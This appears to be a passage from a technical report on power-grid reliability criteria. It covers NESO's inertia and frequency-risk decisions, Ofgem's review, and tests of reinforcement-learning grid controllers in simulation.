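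Fleet records have the same limitation. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways and comes from cities where it hardly ever snows, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026), so it provides little evidence about driving in winter. An operator can calibrate separate margins for calm and stormy weather, or keep updating them, but each type of weather then needs enough data of its own, and the rarest conditions have the least data.

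### Disturbance sets and what an auditor can check

Hard guarantees avoid the need to demonstrate a very small probability only if the bound on the disturbances has a firm basis. Suppose an operator sets the bound at 20 MW because no error in ten years has exceeded it. By the rule of three, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the probability of exceeding the bound in a given year is at most about 30%. Even a flawless invariance proof does not reduce that uncertainty, because it assumes the bound holds.

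A hard guarantee also assumes that the controller's computer will finish each plan in time. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues point out that it is difficult to establish a tight and true upper limit on a program's running time, because running times on modern hardware often have long tails. A cautious limit wastes computing capacity, much as a cautious error bound wastes capacity on the line. They propose measuring how much late results affect the whole system instead of treating each one as a failure.

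A proof can also be wrong or describe something other than the installed system. Littlewood and Strigini stress the second problem. Engineers can allow for an imperfect model of a bridge by making it stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no comparable margin. An extra 5 MW protects the line against somewhat larger forecast errors, but it might not help if a programming mistake makes the controller raise the flow when it should lower it.

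An auditor can check a claim that a hard constraint holds in parts, by verifying the proof, testing the software and comparing every recorded error with the stated bound. A single larger error would refute that bound. The same measurements help to check a chance constraint, but less decisively. A budget of 0.1% per step is easy to confirm from a year of data, but a yearly risk of 1% is nearly impossible to confirm from one line's overload record.

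Physical bounds, such as the maximum output of a wind farm, are the easiest to audit. An inspector can check the equipment and the settings that limit output without waiting for a rare storm. These bounds are often loose, as with the sixteen wind farms, and the evidence for a tighter bound is again a finite record of past weather.

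## Reliability rules in grid operation

Grid operators list events, such as the failure of a line or a power station, and check that the network would cope with each one. The usual rule is the N-1 criterion, under which the loss of any single relevant element must not push the rest of the system beyond its limits. Because they check listed events rather than estimate how often the network will exceed its limits, operators have mostly avoided having to demonstrate very small probabilities.

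### The N-1 criterion

Let C be the list of events, and let x_c(u) be the state the network reaches after event c if the operator has chosen plan u. The N-1 criterion requires

x_c(u) ∈ X for every event c in C

where X is the safe set. This is a hard constraint whose disturbance set is a finite list. It contains no probabilities, so a line that fails every year and one that fails once a century restrict the plan equally.

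Suppose a second, identical line runs alongside the 100 MW line, and if either line fails, the other takes over its flow. The N-1 criterion then limits the two lines to a combined 100 MW, although together they could carry 200 MW. The rule does not cover the loss of both lines, and it does not cover forecast errors unless the operator adds a margin. If the planned total is exactly 100 MW, the actual total is higher half the time, and a line failure then overloads the other line. Reducing the chance that the total exceeds 100 MW to 0.1% takes the same 12.4 MW margin as before.

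*Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026) explains that the British version of the rule makes some allowance for likelihood. NESO, the National Energy System Operator, runs Great Britain's grid, and Keith Bell, a professor of power systems, reviewed its methods for the regulator, Ofgem. The British list also includes the loss of a double-circuit overhead line, a rarer event that is allowed to cut off up to 1,500 MW of supply. In bad weather that limit falls to 300 MW, if the extra security does not cost much. Bell notes that overhead lines can fail 1,000 or even 10,000 times as often in bad weather as in normal conditions.

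The criterion also allows time for correction. A line may carry more than its continuous rating for, say, 20 minutes after a failure if the operator can bring the flow down within that time. A controller that acts every five minutes would have several chances to do so.

According to Bell, the total risk from events outside the list usually goes unexamined under security standards and is implicitly assumed to be small. That risk depends heavily on how correlated the failures are. Suppose each of twenty lines fails once a year on average, and the operator needs half an hour after each failure to secure the network against the next. A second line fails within that half hour about once in 46 years if failures are independent, but about once every two years if half of all failures happen in storms that cover 1% of the year.

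### Probabilities in planning, and the GARPUR proposal

Planners already use probabilities to decide how much generating capacity a country needs. Their usual measure is the loss-of-load expectation, the average number of hours a year in which available supply falls short of demand. The British standard is three hours a year, which is 36 five-minute steps, or 0.034% of the time. Because the standard limits only the average, one 30-hour shortage every ten years would meet it as well as three hours every year. It also covers only capacity, and a country with plenty of power stations can still black out if a fault spreads.

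The European research project GARPUR, which ran from 2013 to 2017, proposed bringing probabilities into daily operation as well. Its criterion has four parts:

- **A socio-economic objective.** The operator minimises the expected cost of running the system plus the expected cost of interruptions to customers.
- **A reliability target.** The system must stay within acceptable limits with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This is a chance constraint.
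- **A discarding rule.** The operator may leave events out of the analysis as long as their combined expected cost stays below a set amount.
- **A relaxation rule.** If no plan meets the target, the operator relaxes the requirements in a prescribed way.

The discarding rule applies to the total because small risks add up. An event that happens once in 10,000 years and costs £100 million contributes only £10,000 a year, but a thousand such events contribute £10 million a year. Lubin and colleagues suggest raising ε when no plan satisfies the chance constraint. The relaxation rule addresses the same problem, but it fixes in advance how the operator may relax the criterion.

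The N-1 criterion is a special case of a chance-constrained criterion in which the analysis includes only single failures, the allowed probability of violation (ε) is zero, and interruptions carry no cost. The grid must then survive every listed failure with a nonzero probability, so the size of that probability doesn't matter.

The project tried out parts of the approach with transmission system operators, but it did not replace the fixed lists. According to Bell, operators around the world still use security standards based on defined sets of credible events. He accepts that risk can in principle be calculated by multiplying each disturbance's probability by its impact and adding up the results, but considers this extremely difficult for a large power system.

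### The power cut of August 2019

Great Britain has moved partway towards such a calculation for one quantity, the frequency of its alternating current. The frequency stays at 50 Hz when generation matches demand and falls when a power station is suddenly lost. At 48.8 Hz, relays begin to disconnect customers automatically to protect the rest of the system.

In Bell's account, a brief short circuit on a single overhead line caused a dip in voltage on 9 August 2019. Two large generating units disconnected, although grid rules require them to stay connected through such a dip. Small generators on local networks also disconnected, probably because protective devices falsely registered a loss of connection to the main grid. The event affected more than a million customers, according to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026).

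The short circuit was an ordinary event of the kind an N-1 list contains, but it led to a power cut because several generators responded to it incorrectly. An N-1 check can miss such failures because it relies on a model of how equipment responds to predict the state after each event.

In 2020, the British standard began to require a regular Frequency Risk and Control Report. In it, the operator estimates how likely various events are to disturb the frequency, compares the cost of protecting against them, and proposes which ones to secure against. The operator must follow the latest edition that Ofgem has approved.

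### Inertia and fast response

The operator has two main ways to limit a fall in frequency. One is inertia, the energy stored in the spinning parts of generators and motors, which slows the fall. The other is fast response, extra power that arrives within about a second, currently from batteries. If a power station producing ΔP disconnects and the remaining machines store energy E, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

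ΔP × 50 / (2E) hertz per second

NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) proposed lowering the minimum inertia from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s). The new minimum is based on a worst case of losing 1.8 GW, the largest single loss NESO expects in future. To keep the frequency from falling faster than 0.5 Hz per second, the grid would need 90 GVA.s after the loss, plus about 12 GVA.s beforehand to cover the inertia lost with the unit.

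NESO divides the events into three groups: the loss of a single unit, a network fault that disconnects a unit and perhaps small generators nearby, and the near-simultaneous loss of several units. Its policy is to keep the frequency between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz after every event in the first group. The protection needed for this also covers most events in the other two groups, but NESO does not buy enough to cover them all.

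The policy therefore combines a hard constraint on a list of events with an estimate of the risk from all other events in the model. With only single losses secured, NESO estimated that frequency would fall below 49.2 Hz once in 7.28 years with a minimum inertia of 120 GVA.s, and once in 7.24 years with a minimum of 102 GVA.s. The risk hardly changes because NESO buys slightly more fast response when there is less inertia. The lower minimum would save about £96 million a year.

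NESO proposed spending a small part of this on additional response:

| Extra fast response, at 102 GVA.s | Extra cost a year | Falls below 49.5 Hz | Falls below 49.2 Hz | Chance of a fall below 49.2 Hz in ten years | Falls below 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 2.85 a year | 1 in 7 years | 75% | 1 in 26 years |
| 100 MW (existing policy) | £1.61m | 2.56 a year | 1 in 13 years | 54% | 1 in 29 years |
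| 200 MW (proposed) | £3.23m | 1.85 a year | 1 in 23 years | 35% | 1 in 30 years |
| 300 MW | £4.84m | 0.5 a year | 1 in 28 years | 30% | 1 in 31 years |

The ten-year figures assume that events are independent and equally likely at all times. Under the same assumption, an average of one event in 23 years corresponds to a 35% chance of at least one event in ten years, and to a chance of about four in ten million in each five-minute step.

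NESO chose 200 MW of response because adding more does less to reduce the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz. The step from 100 to 200 MW costs about £50 million for each fall below 49.2 Hz that it prevents, and the step to 300 MW costs about £200 million. Deciding how much response to buy therefore requires deciding what preventing such a fall is worth. Most of these falls would not disconnect customers, since disconnection starts at 48.8 Hz. The step to 300 MW would also prevent more than one fall below 49.5 Hz every year.

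NESO also considered securing every simultaneous loss in its model, which would have cost about £20 million more a year. This would have reduced the calculated risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz to zero, but only for the events in the model. The added cost was much less than the £96 million saving. However, this hard constraint would at times have required up to 3 GW of fast response, far more than the market could supply, so NESO could not rely on being able to meet it.

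### Where one in 23 years comes from

The 2024 edition estimated the risk at one in 27 years when only single losses are secured. A year later the estimate was one in 7.3 years, although the policy was no less cautious. NESO had reviewed simultaneous losses from 2019 to 2024 and concluded that large ones happen about once every 1.3 years, not once every 20.

The new rate is 0.73 a year. Over six years, that is four or five events, too few to determine the rate precisely. One later event supports the higher rate. On 14 March 2025, three generating units failed almost together, with a combined loss of about 1.8 GW.

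The record is even less informative about the very largest losses, which often exceed 2 GW. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) calculates from six years of data that they occur once in 272 years, but uses once in 30 years to be cautious. Even if none had occurred in those six years, the data would show only, by the rule of three, that they occur no more than once every two years on average, with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of once in 30 years with the same confidence would take 90 years without such a loss.

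This assumption accounts for most of the published figure. According to NESO, the proposed response would let the system withstand the more common type of large simultaneous loss 98.8% of the time. These losses occur 0.73 times a year, so the remaining 1.2% contributes about 0.009 falls below 49.2 Hz a year. The very largest losses, which the system could not withstand, are assumed to occur once in 30 years and contribute another 0.033. Together they come to roughly one fall in 24 years, close to the published figure. If the very largest losses occurred at the calculated rate of once in 272 years, the total would be about one fall in 80 years.

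NESO also makes other cautious assumptions: that the separate losses in a simultaneous event happen at the same instant, that batteries respond as slowly as their contracts allow, and, using a low estimate, that customers' equipment provides little inertia. These assumptions probably make the policy safer, but they also make "one in 23 years" hard to interpret, because the figure is neither a best estimate of how often the event will happen nor an upper limit with a stated confidence level.

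There have been too few actual disconnections to settle the question. Between 1990 and the 2025 report, falling frequency triggered automatic disconnection twice, in 2008 and 2019. Two events in 35 years are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about one in 5 years to one in 145 years.

### Ofgem's review

NESO submitted the proposal in May 2025. Four members of the industry panel that oversees the security standard had supported it and three had abstained. By Bell's count, six of the fifteen responses to Ofgem's own consultation were in favour and nine against.

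In December, Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) directed NESO to submit more information and not to implement the proposals yet. Ofgem could not form an opinion, mainly because NESO had given too little detail about its assumptions. The analysis did not show in numbers why the proposals struck the right balance between cost and the remaining risk.

That decision drew on Bell's review, completed in January 2026. He broadly agreed with the method and did not conclude that lower inertia would be too risky. But when Ofgem asked whether the risk was as low as one in 23 years, Bell answered that it was "impossible" to say from NESO's published work.

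Part of the difficulty was how NESO counted failures. It treats several breakdowns of one unit within 24 hours as a single failure, reasoning that the unit is probably struggling to restart. Bell points out that if the unit reconnects and trips again, the system suffers a second disturbance. NESO treats failures as simultaneous when two or more units trip within ten minutes of each other. Such losses often share a cause, such as a network fault, and multiplying their separate probabilities would then greatly underestimate the chance of their happening together. According to Bell, every automatic disconnection of customers in the past 20 years involved correlated failures.

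He also found too little evidence that the simulations were accurate. They use a single frequency for the whole country, but after a fault the frequency varies by location and can trigger protective devices in only one region. NESO's simulation of the 2019 event did not exactly match the speed or depth of the frequency drop, and its report did not fully explain the difference.

Controller reliability was another concern. Batteries, wind farms and undersea interconnectors depend on software, and many installations may run similar programs, so the same design error could be present in all of them. An update could correct the error everywhere or introduce a new one. Bell wants NESO to have up-to-date models of this equipment and some means of managing software updates. Based on the figures in NESO's table, a shared fault that disabled 200 MW of the batteries would cancel the entire extra holding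 and return the protection against a fall below 49.2 Hz to roughly the one-in-7-years level for as long as the fault lasted.

Bell found no definition of an acceptable risk. The British standard allows the frequency to leave the range from 49.5 to 50.5 Hz only at reasonably infrequent intervals, and relies on NESO's report to define "infrequent", but he could not find a clear definition there. He suggests that the industry discuss which combinations of probability and impact are acceptable, and perhaps give the worst outcomes extra weight. A complete analysis would also include the chance that automatic disconnection of customers fails to stop a collapse. The disconnection scheme was last fully reviewed in 2001, before the growth of small generators on local networks. When the relays disconnect a district now, they also disconnect its generators, which partly offsets the reduction in demand.

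NESO responded in March 2026 with a fuller account of its probabilities and assumptions. A consultancy had rebuilt the frequency simulation in different software and obtained the same results. The match is good evidence that the program solves its equations correctly, but it does not test the event probabilities. NESO also published data from a June 2025 frequency event in which a battery responded faster than its contract required, and reported the same trend across the market.

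Ofgem approved the proposals on 28 May 2026. Its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) gives two reasons. NESO had met the criteria for balancing cost and risk, and the new material explained the assumptions well enough for Ofgem to determine the effect on consumers. Ofgem did not name a maximum acceptable probability. The accepted risk follows from a comparison of costs and would change if fast response became more expensive, so the decision works more like a soft constraint than a chance constraint.

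The two decisions also give different figures for the risk under the old policy. In December, Ofgem gave it as one in 23 years, which included the proposed 200 MW of extra response. In May, Ofgem gave it as one in 7.3 years, which included no extra response. The old policy already included 100 MW, for which NESO's table gives one in 13 years. All three figures came from the same model, so a risk figure in an approval is of little use unless the approval also states which protections the calculation included.

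Some of the evidence may also change after approval. NESO had justified its confidence in the batteries partly by citing strict monitoring and proposed graduated penalties. *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* (ESS News, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Ofgem rejected graduated penalties for batteries that miss their availability target, although the proposal could return. The existing penalties remain, but a safety case that relies on future incentives needs to be reviewed if they are not introduced.

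### Lowering the limit in stages

NESO originally planned to wait five weeks between reducing the minimum inertia to 110 GVA.s and reducing it to 102 GVA.s. After the review, it extended the wait to at least ten weeks at each level. Before moving on, NESO wants at least ten hours of operation within the new inertia range and at least one substantial frequency event under low-inertia conditions, so that it can compare the simulation with the actual event. It will extend the stage if the evidence is insufficient and return to the previous limit if it finds a significant risk.

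Twenty weeks without a fall below 49.2 Hz would provide almost no evidence about whether the risk is one in 23 years, because even if the true risk were ten times as high, there would be an 85% chance of seeing no such event. The smaller event is more informative because it tests the model that NESO uses to predict the effects of larger ones. But it doesn't show how often large simultaneous losses occur, which is the most uncertain part of the calculation.

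### The Iberian blackout

The Iberian grid passed its N-1 checks on the morning of the April 2025 blackout, in which rising voltage and plant disconnections reinforced each other. An N-1 analysis could in principle have revealed this danger if it had started from the right conditions and modelled how each plant would react to high voltage. The British standard requires an assessment to include all the consequences of an initial event. Bell notes that this is difficult in practice, and that engineers often simplify by calculating only the final steady state. Such a calculation can miss a chain of disconnections that prevents the system from reaching that state.

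A chance constraint or a whole-deployment bound would have counted the blackout as a violation, but applying either would have required an estimate of the blackout's probability. Data on individual plant failures would not have been enough for that estimate, because the disconnections shared a cause. A probability for "simultaneous losses" based on past incidents might have partly accounted for the shared cause, but probably not for a loss that kept growing until the whole system collapsed.

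The closest match would have been a hard constraint on voltage that kept enough controllable equipment available to stop such a chain from starting. Its disturbance set would have had to include disconnections that become more likely as the voltage rises. An engineer who knew enough to specify that set could also have added the scenario to an N-1 list or estimated its probability. The choice of criterion seems to matter less here than whether the model includes the link between voltage and disconnections.

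The British frequency report would not have covered it either, because its model does not include voltages. Bell recommends that NESO review the risk that brief overvoltages could disconnect generators. He quotes a proposal to amend the British grid rules, according to which the rules contain no specific limits on temporary overvoltage.

### Approving a policy and approving a controller

In the British case, Ofgem approved minimum amounts of inertia and fast response, not an autonomous controller. People in NESO's control room still choose the actions, and they may take extra precautions in severe weather or at other times of high risk. The estimate of one in 23 years is for a system with these people in place, so a designer could not use it as evidence for a controller that replaces them.

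Some parts of the system act without human approval. A battery that provides the fast response must start within 0.55 seconds and reach full output within one second, which leaves no time for an operator to approve the action. The relays that disconnect customers are also automatic. These devices react to a measured frequency according to a fixed rule, so a tester can directly check their response to every relevant frequency. A dispatch controller, however, would choose among many possible actions in a network whose state never repeats exactly, so a similar test could cover only a small fraction of the situations it might meet.

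Before accepting a probabilistic argument about a national grid, the regulator Ofgem asked for the derivation of the probabilities, evidence that the simulations matched real events, information about whether the protective services would be available, and a plan for introducing the change. Approval came just over a year after submission. A company that retrained its dispatch controller every month could not repeat such a review for each version, so the approval would have to be based on something that stays the same, such as a safety filter.

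After a blackout, an investigator must also be able to tell whether the controller complied with its criterion. Bell gives this as one of the original purposes of the British security standard, but finds the standard's frequency rules now too ambiguous to serve it. The rules list events for which the frequency must stay acceptable, then refer to NESO's report for the events that count, without making clear whether the report adds to the list or replaces it. A control-room engineer can ask a colleague or a lawyer what the rule means, but an autonomous controller must be given a single list, with numerical limits, before it starts.

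## Tests of learned controllers on power grids

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train controllers for simulated power grids since at least 2019. Few of these controllers are designed to withstand a specified list of events or to keep the probability of a violation below a stated level. Most learn from a reward for keeping the grid running or a penalty for breaking its limits, so the limits are soft constraints. The tests measure how often such a controller fails in a simulator, and some also compare it with a conventional controller.

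### The power-network competitions

The best-known tests are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French transmission operator RTE and its partners held between 2019 and 2023. Like the controller on the 100 MW line, a controller in these competitions acts every five minutes. It can reroute power at little cost by changing how lines connect inside substations, or pay to change the output of generators. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, which can start a cascade. The run ends when any customer loses supply, so the competitions tolerate short overloads and count only a loss of supply as failure.

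Test runs in the first competition lasted one to three days, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). By 2020 they lasted a week, or 2,016 steps. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition's two tracks, each with 24 test weeks spread over the year. In one track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable energy varied, and competitors did not know the test values in advance.

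A team from the technology company Baidu won both tracks with a controller rewarded only for how long it kept the grid running. But all of the top three controllers failed in nine of the 24 weeks with an opponent and in seven of the 24 with varying renewables. Nine failures in 24 weeks would amount to almost 20 blackouts a year, but the organisers had picked difficult weeks, so this figure does not predict performance in an ordinary year.

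Almost all of the nine failures in the track with an opponent happened in winter, when high demand loads the network heavily. The seven failures in the other track all had renewable shares of 27% or 32%, and 32% was slightly above anything in the training data. Marot and colleagues consider some of these weeks nearly impossible. Three of the seven began with so many overloads that no controller could have prepared for them, and two of the nine seemed to require tools the competitors did not have, such as cutting off some customers. But four of the nine looked manageable by switching lines alone, so poor decisions also caused blackouts.

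In one December run, the opponent disconnected a very high-voltage line at six in the morning. Over the next four hours, the Baidu controller kept the grid running by making 20 changes, some in combinations that human operators would find hard to analyse. It failed after a later attack that Marot and colleagues believe a human could most probably have handled. They conclude that such a controller is better regarded as an assistant than a fully autonomous operator. However, they also list this run among the two that seemed nearly impossible, which makes the example less clear.

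The 2021 competition required controllers to raise an alarm when they needed human help. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) reports that the two best controllers each avoided a blackout in 16 of 24 scenarios. The best controller gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failures, and the second-best in four. An operator relying on these alarms to know when to take over would have missed three or four of the eight blackouts, depending on the controller.

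### Newer results on the same simulator

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, reused the 14-substation network from the first competition but extended the runs to four weeks, or 8,064 steps. When a line approaches its limit, their controller uses up to 250 simulations to search through possible sequences of switching actions before choosing one. The grid survived for 98.43% of the four weeks on average, compared with 91.8% under a strong learned controller that does not search ahead and 10.5% with no intervention. Zetto and colleagues describe this benchmark as effectively solved.

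The 98.43% is an average survival time, and the share of runs without a blackout is lower. Runs ended 127 steps early on average, with a standard deviation of 515 steps, which implies that at least about 6% of them ended in a blackout. A year contains thirteen four-week periods, so if they are independent and equally risky, the chance of at least one blackout in a year is more than 50%. The actual risk may be higher, because the 98.43% averages the best result from each of four training runs.

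A 1% limit on yearly blackout risk would allow a blackout in only about one run in 1,300. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 3,900 runs without a blackout, by the rule of three. Zetto and colleagues tested on about 100. A simulator could supply the remaining runs, but the result would apply only to the simulated grid.

The choice of reward made a large difference. The best controller was rewarded simply for surviving. Average survival fell to 4,484 steps, or 56% of the run, when the reward combined several objectives. Restricting the controller to a short list of switching actions did not help either. Zetto and colleagues suggest that a short list may leave out the actions that would save the grid in extreme congestion.

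### A limit of zero overloads

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers that switch 54 generators on and off and set their output in a simulated transmission network with 118 nodes. The simulation runs in half-hour steps, or 17,520 steps a year. One controller was trained with the expected total cost of overloads limited to zero. Formally, this limit is as strict as a chance constraint with ε = 0, but the training algorithm (a Lagrangian method) enforces it by raising a penalty for as long as overloads continue, and it may never eliminate them.

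| Controller | Operating cost per day | Steps with an overload | Overloaded steps per year | Steps with an overload under tighter line limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no constraint | £1.58m | 35.5% | 6,200 | 49.3% |
| Conventional merit order | £2.89m | 12.4% | 2,200 | 33.7% |
| Learned, limit of zero | £3.50m | 5.9% | 1,000 | 15.6% |
| All generators kept on | £4.34m | 3.5% | 600 | 5.0% |

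The constrained controller caused fewer than half as many overloads as the merit-order rule and cost 21% more. It never ran short of reserve, but it overloaded a line about 1,000 times a year. Keeping every generator on was safer than either learned controller, though it cost the most. Even this rule caused overloads, so some may be unavoidable in this network without switching lines or reducing demand.

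### Voltage control in local grids

Much recent work on safe reinforcement learning for grids concerns voltage control in local networks, where voltage has to stay within a few percent of its nominal value. The conventional method is droop control, in which each device adjusts its power according to a fixed curve when the local voltage rises or falls.

Pan and colleagues compared learned controllers with droop control on a 33-node local network, using half-hour steps. The learned controllers could reduce or delay the demand of six flexible loads. Voltages were allowed to be up to 6% above or below nominal, and each node outside that range at a given step counted as one violation.

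| Controller | Violations per step | Violations per year |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.207 | 3,600 |
| Droop | 0.070 | 1,200 |
| Learned, expected-cost limit of zero | 0.017 | 300 |
| Learned, no constraint | 0.0003 | 6 |

The learned controller without a constraint had the fewest violations. It was rewarded for reducing energy losses in the network, and cutting demand probably both reduces losses and prevents low voltage. According to Pan and colleagues, violations became so rare during training that the constrained algorithm had little to learn from, and it settled on a less effective strategy.

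The low figure of six violations a year is uncertain because it comes from only about four violations in 12,000 simulated steps. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from two to fifteen a year. The controller also cut customers' demand by about 17 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day and delayed another 11 MWh, while droop changed demand by less than 1 MWh. Much of the controller's advantage over droop may therefore come from cutting and delaying more of customers' demand.

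A record without violations can mean little. In the same group's test on a network with 141 nodes, most of the learned controllers had no violations, but droop and a network with no control had none either. Their results differed only when Pan and colleagues narrowed the permitted range from 6% to 4% either side of nominal. The best learned controllers then violated it in 4.9 of the 48 steps in a day, droop in 6.0 and the uncontrolled network in 8.7, or about 1,800, 2,200 and 3,200 steps a year.

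In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) combine a limit on expected voltage violations with a program that imitates a human operator during training. Before each action takes effect, the program calculates the resulting voltages. If any would leave the permitted range, it switches equipment or adjusts a battery to correct them, and the controller learns from the correction. In the final test, the controller ran without this program on a 13-node network with voltages permitted to vary by up to 5% from nominal.

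Akter and Nazaripouya's controller, trained with corrections, had no violations in 50 runs of 24 steps each. If a step is one hour, that is 1,200 hours, and by the rule of three the result is compatible with up to 22 violating hours a year. The largest deviation was 4.89%, just inside the limit. A controller with the same type of constraint, but trained without the corrections, had 0.41% of its measured voltages outside the range. With hourly steps, that is about 36 hours a year at an average measuring point. The study compared only learned controllers, so its results do not show whether droop control would have done as well.

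*Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) uses electric cars to support the voltage and counts the hours in which the network's average voltage is more than 5% too low. Under mild loading, there were 13 such hours without control and 6 with either the learned controller or droop control. With constraints on the use of the cars, there were 12 with the learned controller and 11 with droop control. Under aggressive loading, there were 17 with or without control, probably because the cars could not supply enough power. These loading conditions do not represent a typical year, so a yearly figure based on these counts would mean little.

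The safety filter in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) comes closest to a hard constraint in this group. With it, voltage violations stayed at zero throughout training. Two controllers trained with penalties instead of the filter had many violations at first and reduced them only after about 500 training runs. This matters if a controller keeps learning after deployment, because the violations would then occur on a real network.

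### Why the simulated rates may not carry over

All of these yearly figures assume that the real grid behaves like the simulator. The competitions offer some evidence of what happens when conditions change. They used a scale on which doing nothing scores 0 and finishing every run scores 80. A controller trained without an opponent scored 58 in a competition without one, but only 19 in a competition with one. The Baidu controller, which had trained against an opponent, scored 71 and 61 respectively. Training on a difficulty clearly helps, but designers can only include the difficulties they think of.

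The constrained dispatch controller had a similar weakness. When Pan and colleagues tightened the line limits, its overloads rose from about 1,000 to 2,700 a year. Kushwaha and Biron list such changes in conditions as an open problem even for learned controllers with a mathematical certificate of stability, because the changes may invalidate the certificate.

Simulators also give controllers unusually good information. In the 2020 competition, a controller could see the complete state of the network and test an action in the simulator before choosing it. All of the top ten teams in each track tested actions this way. These tests used the same physical model as the competition itself, so the main uncertainty was about future supply, demand and line failures. On a real grid, the model would contain errors, and some measurements would be wrong or missing. A voltage controller cannot reliably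 correct violations that are not measured. NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* reports that German operators of local networks often know very little about the state of individual lines.

RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes the organisation's simulations of a grid shared by several operators, some of which used AI. As more operators adopted AI, the whole grid's performance began to decline because those without it struggled to respond to unexpected decisions by those using it. A test of one controller on an otherwise passive network cannot detect this problem. RAND also warns that an AI system could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster that its training data hardly covers.

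### What operators use in 2025 and 2026

Grid operators mostly describe machine learning in the control room as a tool for forecasts and advice. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that its real-time tools give insights and recommendations to human operators, who make the decisions.

The American Public Power Association reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the region's reliability standards, has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. A white paper can inform operators and regulators, but it does not authorise a particular controller to act alone.

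Newer American projects are also meant to support people. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes plans by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services to test AI tools in the laboratory's operations centre. The tools would help operators respond to events such as hurricanes and wildfires, and one researcher says the aim is to augment human oversight. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy announced 278 research projects, several on grid operations, according to POWER magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. In Germany, a municipal utility and its research partners developed prototype AI controllers for low-voltage networks in a project that ended in 2023, but NS Energy reports grid control only in simulation.

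A tool that advises operators requires a different kind of evidence from one that acts autonomously. An operator can reject a poor recommendation, so the tool may be useful even if nobody knows exactly how often it is wrong. The operator must still be able to judge each recommendation, and *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats this as a separate challenge from good performance on a benchmark. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who saw automation as essential but had concerns about its reliability. Some of their hesitation came from working with outdated systems and too many tools. The sample is too small to show how common these views are.

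Some AI systems already act without a person approving each action, mainly outside the control room. RAND describes systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings or shift electricity use to cheaper hours. Mistakes by these systems would usually be reversible and affect one building at a time. RAND also reports that grid operators use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault may involve automatic switching, but it is a much narrower task than dispatching a whole network.

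No grid operator or regulator appears to have published an approval for a learned controller to dispatch or switch a transmission grid without human decisions, so there is no known example of such an approval that cites a permitted violation probability, per step or for a whole deployment.
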